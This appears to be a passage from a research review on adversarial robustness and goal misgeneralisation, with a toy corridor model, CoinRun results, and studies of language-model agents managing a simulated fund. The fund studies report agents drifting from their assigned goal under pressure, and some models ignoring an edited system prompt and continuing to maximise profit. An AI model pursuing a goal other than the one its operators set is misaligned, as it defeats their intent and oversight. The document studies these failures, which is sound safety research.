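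The coin frame has this structure if we read "label" as "correct action". Moving the coin is a change of length 6.1 that alters the correct action, while brightening the room is a larger change, of length 11.1, that does not. An agent robust to every change of length 11.1 or less would therefore have to ignore where the coin is.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that matches differences in meaning is as hard as solving the task itself. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

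The researchers tested whether the failure occurs in trained networks using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. It was then the only image collection on which training had produced robustness at large radii. Their program took a test digit, such as an 8, and searched for the closest training digit with a different label, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size that don't affect how people read a digit. It then changed the 8 to look more like that match. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, while another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor.

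Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. The fewest-pixels version succeeded for 55 of 100 digits, changing about 26 pixels on average in those cases. The ℓ∞ version succeeded for 21 of 100 digits at a radius of 0.3 and for 37 at 0.4. The researcher changed what people saw in 88% of cases when working by hand at 0.4.

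Tramèr and colleagues gave the digits altered at 0.4 to a classifier with a certified defence. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, it keeps the correct label under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits from the program, the classifier gave the original label 96 times but agreed with the people on only 63, nearly all of them digits that people still read as before. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. The proof is correct, but the label should have changed for many of these digits.

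Robust training also made networks worse at noticing such changes. Among digits that the program had successfully altered at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Across networks trained at different radii, agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits and probably nothing like the altered ones.

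These are small experiments on an old and easy dataset, and the failure has partial remedies. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotations and shifts to the training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, although networks trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trained a network both on examples whose label should stay the same and on examples whose label should change. Training on both at once gave relatively high robustness to each. The paper also found that the earlier program didn't correctly label the digits it produced, so people had to label them, and the remedy therefore depends on someone who already knows which changes matter.

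Later work on photographs found that even changes within the standard radii can alter what an image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255 and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those images. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label, and some of these showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the 727, most people and the network agreed on the same new label. The benchmark still counted these cases as errors, even though the network had changed its answer for a reason that people could see.

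From these labels, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set. The estimate is based on only three raters and on the assumption that people would correctly label every image that the network did. If the estimate is roughly correct, a network could reach 100% only by ignoring changes that alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) raises the same objection to the radius of 8/255.

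The direction of a change can matter much more than its length. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. All the changes had an ℓ2 length of at most 30. Random changes of that size hardly affect what people see, and changes designed to fool an ordinary network also had little effect. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to design the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers chose the new animal in advance, people reported it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

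A length of 30 is far larger than the radius of 1 that the best networks certify on photographs. At today's certified radii, excessive invariance is a minor worry for any photograph whose important object is reasonably large and clear. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the conflict wasn't yet visible on ImageNet because nobody could train networks to be robust enough there. But a defender who wants certificates to cover changed circumstances needs much larger radii, which include more of the changes that an agent should notice.

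### One word in a sentence

In text, a one-word edit can reverse an instruction, as when "Delete every file except the backups" becomes "Delete every file including the backups". Rewording the original as "Keep the backups and remove everything else" changes almost every word but asks for the same thing. Counting changed words therefore ranks these edits in the wrong order, just as the ℓ2 norm did with the coin and the lighting. Language models turn words into vectors, and one could measure distances between those instead. But similar vectors don't guarantee similar meanings either.

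Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested the effects of robust training in this setting. One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT-based model was 99.3% confident that a sentence about employers who have continued to operate motor vehicles follows from one about employers who are still driving. When the researchers replaced "Employers" with "employee" in the first sentence, the model was 99.5% confident that it still followed.

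They then trained models with SAFER, a method that makes a model smoother by randomly swapping words for near-synonyms during training. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10%. But it raised the success rate of antonym attacks, which replace a single word with its antonym and succeed if the model's answer stays the same, from 56% to 67%. BERT showed the same pattern with a smaller rise, from 56% to 63%. These antonym figures are somewhat too high, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. That doesn't explain the rise under robust training as easily, since the same kind of attack produced the figures before and after.

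Chen and colleagues also trained models to place a sentence near versions that swap in synonyms and far from versions that swap in antonyms. The better of two variants reduced RoBERTa's antonym failures to 33%, but synonym attacks still succeeded 28% of the time, barely less often than with normal training. As with the digits, the improvement came from training the model on which changes alter the meaning.

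### Language-model agents that drift from their goals

Agents built on language models often receive their goal as text, and everything that happens afterwards adds more text to their input. Two studies have measured which additions lead such an agent away from its goal. Their models were not trained for smoothness in any norm, so the results don't show whether smoothness would have helped, but they do show what kind of change shifts a goal given as text.

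Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the text at the start of the agent's input, set the agent's goal as either maximum profit or minimum carbon emissions. In each simulated quarter, the agent looked up share prices and bought or sold shares. It also received news reports and emails from worried stakeholders that favoured the other goal, but none contained a direct instruction to change goals.

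The researchers sorted the shares into those that served the assigned goal and those that served its rival. They then compared a run under pressure with a calm baseline run:

drift = share of the budget spent on the assigned goal in the baseline run − the same share under pressure.

If an agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission shares in the calm run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and the researchers count drift in the other direction as 0. They averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

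When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences that called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal and told it to ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the drift. Those sentences are a tiny part of an input that can grow to tens of thousands of tokens.

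In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Most agents drifted even with the stronger prompt, and they drifted more after longer profit phases. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still bought the right shares in all 240 runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens. Agents tended to fail more by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

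A longer profit phase means both more text and more examples of the agent chasing profit, so Arike and colleagues tried to separate the two. In one test, they replaced the whole phase with a single message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original. Drift fell substantially for every model, except on one of the two measures for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tens of thousands of repeated tokens therefore caused much less drift than the same amount of text about chasing profit.

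Next, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies during the profit phase with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and it rose more in the models that had drifted more before. The researchers see this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind that reading were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings also can't place any trades, and failing to trade counts as drift, so a high score here may reflect an agent that has stopped functioning rather than one with a new goal.

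*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 quarters of pressure, these models showed practically no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let them take over for 10 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the direction of the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

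When models took over from a run that had a temporary goal for 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Several others identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. This isn't obviously a change of goal. Some of it looks like poor execution or a misreading of the task, and a more explicit prompt fixed the problem for GPT-5-mini in one experiment. The inherited drift was much weaker in a second setting, where the agents set the order of patients in an emergency room.

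Most models drifted more in the 32-quarter runs than in the 16-quarter runs, and Menon and colleagues suggest that length may play a part. But a longer record also contains more decisions in pursuit of the temporary goal, so this comparison mixes length with content, which the message with one repeated token did not.

Another of their tests is closest to the reversed-instruction case. After a model had maximised profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for minimum emissions, left the rest of the record unchanged, and let the same model continue. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The edit was tiny compared with the length of the record, but it should have reversed almost every later trade.

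## How a smooth agent can pursue the wrong goal

The argument's third premise is that the goal the system acquired in training was the intended one. Training supports this premise only if it includes cases where pursuing a different goal would have earned less reward. Often it includes none, because some other goal leads to the same actions as the intended one in every training case. The smoothest goal that fits the training data need not be the intended one, as a small example shows.

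### A coin at the end of a corridor

An agent stands at position a in a corridor that runs from 0 to 10, and a coin lies at position c. The agent's network takes a and c as input and computes a score. The agent moves right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. The designers want the agent to reach the coin. In every training episode, the coin lies at the right end, where c = 10.

Two scores fit this training perfectly:

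coin score = c − a

right-end score = 10 − a

An agent with the first score heads for the coin, while an agent with the second heads for the end of the corridor. When c is 10, both scores are the same at every position, so more training with c = 10 can't distinguish between them.

The two scores do differ in smoothness. When a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, its Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean length of its weight vector. The right-end score has weights of −1 on a and 0 on c, so its constant is 1. The coin score has weights of −1 and 1, so its constant is √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on the Lipschitz constant therefore selects the right-end score. The network can fit the training data without responding to c, and any response to c makes it more sensitive.

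Suppose the agent is at a = 5 and the coin is at c = 3. The coin score is −2, so an agent using that score moves left, which is correct. The right-end score is 5, so an agent using that score moves right, away from the coin. With a single score, the decision flips where the score reaches zero, so the certified radius is the score's absolute value divided by its Lipschitz constant. This radius is 5/1 = 5 for the wrong move and 2/√2, or about 1.41, for the correct one. The larger radius guarantees that the agent using the right-end score will still move right if someone moves the coin to any other position below 8.

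Dividing the coin score by √2 would lower its Lipschitz constant to 1, but rescaling any network's output leaves its certified radii unchanged. At a = 5 with the coin in its usual place, the certified radius is 3.54 for the coin score and 5 for the right-end score. Training for large certified radii therefore also favours the right end.

The result also holds for scores that aren't weighted sums. Any score that matches the training scores must equal 10 when a = 0 and c = 10. The test point (a = 5, c = 3) is √(5² + 7²) ≈ 8.6 away from there, so a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 must be at least 10 − 8.6 = 1.4 at the test point. That is positive, so the agent moves right. A network that matches the training scores can make the agent move left at this point only if its Lipschitz constant is above about 1.16.

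### The same corridor with different inputs

Suppose the network instead receives the signed distance to the coin, c − a, together with the position a. These two numbers carry the same information as the original inputs. Each score now uses only one input, so both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and smoothness no longer distinguishes them.

However, a blend of the two is smoother than either. Every weighted sum that matches the training scores has the form

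score = k · (c − a) + (1 − k) · (10 − a),

where k is the weight on the coin. The agent then heads for the point k · c + (1 − k) · 10. With k = 1 that point is the coin, and with k = 0 it is the right end. In the new inputs, the Lipschitz constant is √(k² + (1 − k)²), which is smallest at k = 1/2. The smoothest fit is therefore half of each score. At the test point it gives half of −2 plus half of 5, which is 1.5, so the agent still moves right. It would come to rest around 6.5, having reached neither the coin nor the end.

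Finally, suppose the inputs are the same but the position is recorded in units twice as large. The network then needs twice the weight on the position to get the same effect, so relying on the position reduces smoothness more than before. The smoothest fit now has k = 0.8, and the agent moves left at the test point.

| Inputs to the network | Weight on the coin (k) in the smoothest fit | Where the agent heads when c = 3 | Move at a = 5 |
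|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0 | 10 | Right (wrong) |
| c − a and a | 0.5 | 6.5 | Right (wrong) |
| c − a and a/2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | Left (correct) |

The corridor and the training episodes are the same in all three rows, but the agent's behaviour at the test point changes with how the inputs are represented. It also depends on the norm. If we measure changes in ℓ∞, every blend in the second row with k between 0 and 1 has a constant of exactly 1, so smoothness gives no reason to prefer one over another. A designer could choose inputs and units that push k close to 1, but they would already need to know that the distance to the coin is what matters.

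If the designers had instead wanted the agent to reach the right end, with the coin only as decoration, the training episodes and rewards would have been identical. A smoothness penalty would therefore select the same score, and with the inputs a and c, that score would now be the intended one. Nothing in the training data or the penalty indicates which of the two goals the designers had in mind, so smoothness can select the intended goal only by luck or because the designers chose the encoding with that goal in mind.

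### CoinRun

The same kind of tie occurs in real networks. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing agents on levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

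Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin on the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain how a model can draw the wrong lesson from its training.

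"Run to the end" is itself ambiguous, because the coin, the end wall and the direction "right" always went together in training. To test whether the agent was seeking the wall or moving right, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

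The training method uses a second network output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. The two outputs share most of one network and had the same training, but they generalized differently.

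Agents that run right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that alternates at random between three ways of moving right. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

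The coin may have attracted the agents after all, but only weakly. In a comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

There is also some evidence that these agents hardly register the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure. It mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. The researchers then trained a separate program to decide when to call the expert, using the test levels themselves. Given the screen as input, this program called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never otherwise. Given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time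 with the coin in view and 13.4% of the time without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This is indirect evidence from one kind of agent, but it fits the corridor example, where the smoothest network for the inputs a and c gives the coin's position a weight of zero.

An agent's confidence is therefore also a poor warning sign. In the corridor, the wrong move had the larger certificate. In CoinRun, using measures of the agent's uncertainty to decide when to call the expert worked worse than calling at random moments.

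### How networks settle ties

Smoothness may not reliably select the intended goal, and the existing results don't show another simple tendency in neural networks that does. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that its choice depended more on colour than on shape. By contrast, the agents that Brown and Young trained in small mazes tended to pursue objects with the same shape as their training target, and crosses attracted them most.

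Brown and Young found that agents that had already learned to value one feature of a target were slower to value its other features, so reversing the order of two training stages could change what an agent ended up pursuing. They modeled an agent's preferences with a few hidden variables, simulated how training would change them, and predicted the agent's choices in new mazes with good accuracy. This makes it more plausible that developers could one day predict which goal a network will learn when several fit its training equally well. But a developer who can predict that an agent will prefer crosses may still have intended it to pursue something else.

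### Defining goal misgeneralisation

Armstrong and colleagues turn the CoinRun failure into a formal definition. Let R be the intended reward function, E the set of training environments and E′ the set of test environments. Write π for the agent's policy and π^R for a policy that earns the most reward under R. The agent's goal misgeneralises if there is another reward function R′ such that

in E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

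in E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ differs from π^R.

In training, the agent acts as a maximiser of either R or R′ would. In the test environments, it still acts like a maximiser of R′, but a maximiser of R would act differently. In the corridor, R rewards reaching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right end. E contains the episodes with c = 10, and E′ contains the rest.

R′ appears in both lines of the definition, so goal misgeneralisation by definition requires the goal to stay constant. The right-end agent computes 10 − a in both training and the test, and it pursues the same goal throughout, but that goal does not match the intended one.

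The definition covers too much, as did the broad notion of a behavioural objective, which applied even to a bottle cap. An agent that breaks down and walks into walls "maximises" a reward for walking into walls. Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test, meant to exclude such cases, which compares a goal-directed agent with a mere "device". They tried it on simulated paths through a grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random once the starting point had moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. Shah and colleagues add a different condition, that the system must still be *able* to achieve the intended goal in the test environment. They count a system as able to do a task if a little further training or a suitable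 prompt would get it to do the task well.

A tie between goals can also have a definition of its own, without reference to any particular agent. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training. They then prove a result about what can follow. Suppose three things hold:

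1. The training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another one.
2. In some situation outside training, every policy that is best for the other objective is very bad for the intended one.
3. The training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training.

Under these conditions, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the other objective in new situations. The proof is short because, by the third condition, nothing excludes such an agent. The examples extend beyond games. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the training labels equally well, but they give different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

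The theorem doesn't cover training with a smoothness penalty, because such training doesn't treat all optimal agents alike and so violates the third condition. In general, a well-chosen preference among tied goals could avoid the problem, but the corridor shows that smoothness is not such a preference. With the inputs a and c, a smoothness penalty makes the wrong goal a certain result of training there, rather than only a possible one as in the theorem.

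### Nobody seems to have moved the coin for a robust agent

The obvious experiment is to train agents to resist small disturbances on levels where the coin is always at the right, and then move the coin. A literature search found no such experiment in CoinRun or any similar setting. The search did not fully cover work on reinforcement learning with spurious features, so such an experiment may exist.

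Two groups have come close. Oikarinen and colleagues trained robust agents on 200 levels of standard CoinRun and tested them on unfamiliar levels. An agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin, so its average score shows how often it did. An ordinary agent averaged 6.65 without an attack and 3.36 when an attacker could change each input value by up to 5/255. The robust agent averaged 6.66 without an attack and 6.67 with one. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used a policy network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ∞, which averaged 7.33 without an attack and 7.20 with one.

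These are real gains in robustness, but standard CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that runs to the right can earn the same scores. We can't tell from the results which kind of agent either group trained.

A robust agent could also inherit a wrong goal through the training method used by Nie and colleagues. They first trained an ordinary agent as a teacher and recorded its actions in 100,000 game states. They then trained the Lipschitz network to choose the same actions by a wide margin. If the teacher had learned to run right, the student would learn to run right with certified robustness. Even if the teacher had been pursuing the coin, its recorded actions on these levels would mostly have been consistent with running right, so the student's training data would still have done little to distinguish the two goals.

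It isn't clear what the missing experiment would show. The corridor proves that smoothness *can* favour the wrong goal, but CoinRun agents see pixels, and a disturbance of 5/255 is much too small to hide or move a clearly visible coin. Robustness at that radius doesn't force an agent to ignore the coin, so my guess is that robust agents would run past it about as often as ordinary ones do. Researchers have studied which features robust training favours in image classifiers and Atari agents, and their results provide indirect evidence.

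Oikarinen and colleagues state that their method doesn't address robustness to changing environment conditions. They also warn that terms such as "certified defense" and "robustness" may sound very convincing to someone outside the field, and that relying on them too heavily could do harm.

### Breaking the tie with more varied training

The direct remedy is to train on cases where the two goals call for different actions. In the corridor, one such case is enough if the network fits it exactly. At a = 5 and c = 3, the blended score is 5 − 7k and the correct value is −2, so k must be 1. This holds for all three choices of inputs, so the encoding no longer matters.

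Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test if it had been placed randomly in 2% of training levels, and higher shares helped further. The original 100,000 levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right end. Adding more levels would not have helped unless the coin was elsewhere in some of the new ones.

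Sometimes the variety missing from training is less obvious. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters that chase it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields served it well. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than it could have. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem almost completely.

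The number of distinguishing cases training needs depends on the task and on how thoroughly the training method optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that, when rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1 and training stops within ε of the best average, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still pass if the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than ε. With ε = 0.02, an agent could fail completely on 2% of levels without training having to correct it. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the three environments and about 1% in the third.

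The researchers instead tried to minimise the worst expected regret by letting an adversary choose training levels with high regret, so the agent more often meets levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. In a maze where the cheese usually sits in one corner, all versions of this method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it elsewhere.

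The method has two main weaknesses. The adversary has to estimate the best possible result on each level, and in a harder task with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version do worse than ordinary training. The method also depends on distinguishing levels. If the original set contains none, the adversary can find them only if its edits to levels happen to create some. The paper also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels, which designers may find hard to ensure in cases they didn't foresee.

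A smoothness penalty can work against this remedy. Go back to the inputs a and c, and suppose that 2% of training episodes have the coin at 3 and the rest have it at 10. Consider only blends of the two scores, and let training minimise the average squared error plus λ times the square of the Lipschitz constant:

0.02 · 49 · (1 − k)² + λ · (1 + k²).

The factor is 49 because a blend misses the correct score by 7(1 − k) when the coin is at 3. The minimum is at k = 0.98 / (0.98 + λ). With a weak penalty of λ = 0.1, k is 0.91, and the agent correctly moves left at the test point. With λ = 1, k is 0.49, and the agent moves right. At that strength, it would move left only if the coin were moved in more than 5% of the episodes. Training with a strong smoothness constraint may therefore require more variety than training without one.

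When no level with a known reward distinguishes the goals, the agent needs another source of information to tell them apart. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without showing it the rewards. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right end. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical high-scoring picture for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that received no human answer and maximised the average of the two functions reached 65.42%. ACE is proprietary, so it is harder for others to check how well the approach works on other tasks.

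## Whether training against small perturbations favours the right features

Adversarial training can favour one feature over another even when both fit the training data equally well, because small perturbations damage some features more than others. If it tended to favour the features that designers had in mind, the third premise would be more plausible. The results in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) mostly count against this, although the paper describes a version of the more hopeful view as the prevailing one in the few papers that had considered the question. That view is a natural one because a network that an invisible pattern can fool seems to rely on something no person would use, so training that weakness away might push the network towards what people do use.

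A feature is core if it determines the right answer, and spurious if it only accompanies the right answer in the training data. For a bird classifier, the bird is core and the lake behind it is spurious.

### Why an attack rewards using a second feature

Suppose a model predicts a label from a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂ by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training data, both features equal the label, so the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both predict every label perfectly.

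Suppose an attacker can change the input by any δ with an ℓ2 length of at most ε. The prediction moves by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂, and the largest possible change is ε times the length of the weight vector, which occurs when δ points in the same direction as the weights. This worst-case change is ε for weights (1, 0) and √(0.25 + 0.25) · ε, or about 0.71ε, for (0.5, 0.5). Moving half the weight to the spurious feature therefore reduces the worst-case change by 29% and leaves training accuracy unchanged, and no other split reduces it further. The length of the weight vector is also the model's Lipschitz constant, so training against these perturbations favours a small Lipschitz constant, the same preference that selected the wrong goal in the corridor.

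For other norms, the damage is ε times the dual norm of the weights. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight.

Real spurious features match the label less than perfectly, so using them costs some accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues prove a theorem that sets this cost against the benefit. The inputs X follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the correct answer is θ_opt · X plus noise of variance σ_w², where θ_opt is zero on every spurious feature. For a model with weights θ, the average squared error under the worst disturbance of size ε is

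L(θ) = c₂ · σ_θ² + (c₁ · σ_θ + ε · ‖θ‖_q)²,

where ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The term σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_opt) + σ_w² is the model's ordinary squared error. The proof starts from a single input. The attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, which raises the absolute error by exactly ε · ‖θ‖_q. Squaring the result and averaging over the normal distribution gives the formula.

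Let both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that gives half its weight to the spurious one. (Training could also shrink both weights, which this comparison leaves out.)

| Attack | Error, core feature only | Error, half the weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
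| None | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5, spurious values three times as large | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without an attack, the spurious feature makes the model six times worse. The feature helps under the ℓ2 attack because the attacker has to divide one budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by ε at once, so a second feature gives no protection. The last row shows an exception, in which the spurious feature takes values three times as large. The model then needs only a third of the weight to use it, so a change of ε does less damage.

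Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, models relied more on the spurious features as ε grew. Against ℓ∞ attacks, they did so only when the researchers enlarged the spurious features. When the researchers broke the correlation in the test data, performance consistently fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input and that training data are unlimited. The first assumption fits a spurious feature such as the lake behind a bird better than one such as the bird's colour.

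### Large features and high-contrast features

The dual norm also gives a rough idea of which parts of a picture each kind of training will favour. In the earlier game frame, a coin covers 75 numbers and differs from its background by 0.5. Suppose a wall with the same contrast covers 900 numbers. A simple detector gives each of an object's numbers the same weight, and returns 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't. The weight must be about 0.027 for the coin, but only about 0.0022 for the wall.

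An ℓ2 attacker can shift the coin detector by 0.23ε and the wall detector by 0.067ε. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift either one by 2ε, because the wall's many small weights add up to the same total as the coin's. ℓ2 training should therefore favour features that cover a lot of the picture, while ℓ∞ training should favour features with strong contrast, regardless of size. In photographs, the background often covers more of the picture than the object does. This is a heuristic, because real networks are not linear detectors, but it would help explain why ℓ2 training has the stronger effect in the experiments below.

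For ℓ∞ perturbations, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with one hidden layer. It studies an objective that coincides with adversarial training for some loss functions and approximates it for others. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier that, among those with the lowest achievable expected loss, minimises the sum of two terms. One is a measure of the network's complexity, and the other is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which adds up how strongly the output responds to each input number.

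On this mathematical account, ℓ∞ training breaks ties in favour of classifiers that respond to few inputs, whether or not those inputs matter. In the corridor, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 1 for the right-end score and 2 for the coin score, so ℓ∞ training would favour the wrong goal by a wider margin than ℓ2 training would.

### Twenty image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues tested their prediction on ResNet18 and ResNet50. For each architecture, they used networks trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks at five radii and ℓ∞ attacks at five radii. They compared these twenty networks with ordinarily trained ones.

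One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts pictures into nine broad kinds and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same kind in one version, and from a picture of a random kind in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 changes, and five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ changes, had a larger gap than the ordinary network. When backgrounds became random, a ResNet50 trained against ℓ2 changes of length 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

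Waterbirds is another collection of pasted pictures, used to train networks to tell land birds from water birds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The researchers kept each network's features fixed, trained only a new final layer, and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary networks, as did six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The gaps mostly grew with the training radius.

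These robust networks are also less accurate in general, which could distort the comparison. The ordinary ResNet50 classifies 75.8% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 56.1% for the one trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5. Moayeri and colleagues therefore measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each network kept on two other datasets. Robust and ordinary networks kept roughly the same share on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet pictures without changing the background. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and the robust networks kept a smaller share of their accuracy on it than the ordinary ones did. The unusual viewpoints may account for some of that loss, so ObjectNet is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the pasted pictures are.

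The results for ℓ∞ training are mixed, as expected from the theory. However, when the researchers repeated the tests on a wider network, some ℓ∞ versions depended on backgrounds less than the ordinary version did. They note that their theory explains how a model trained with ℓ∞ perturbations could ignore a spurious feature, but not how the training could reduce an existing reliance on one.

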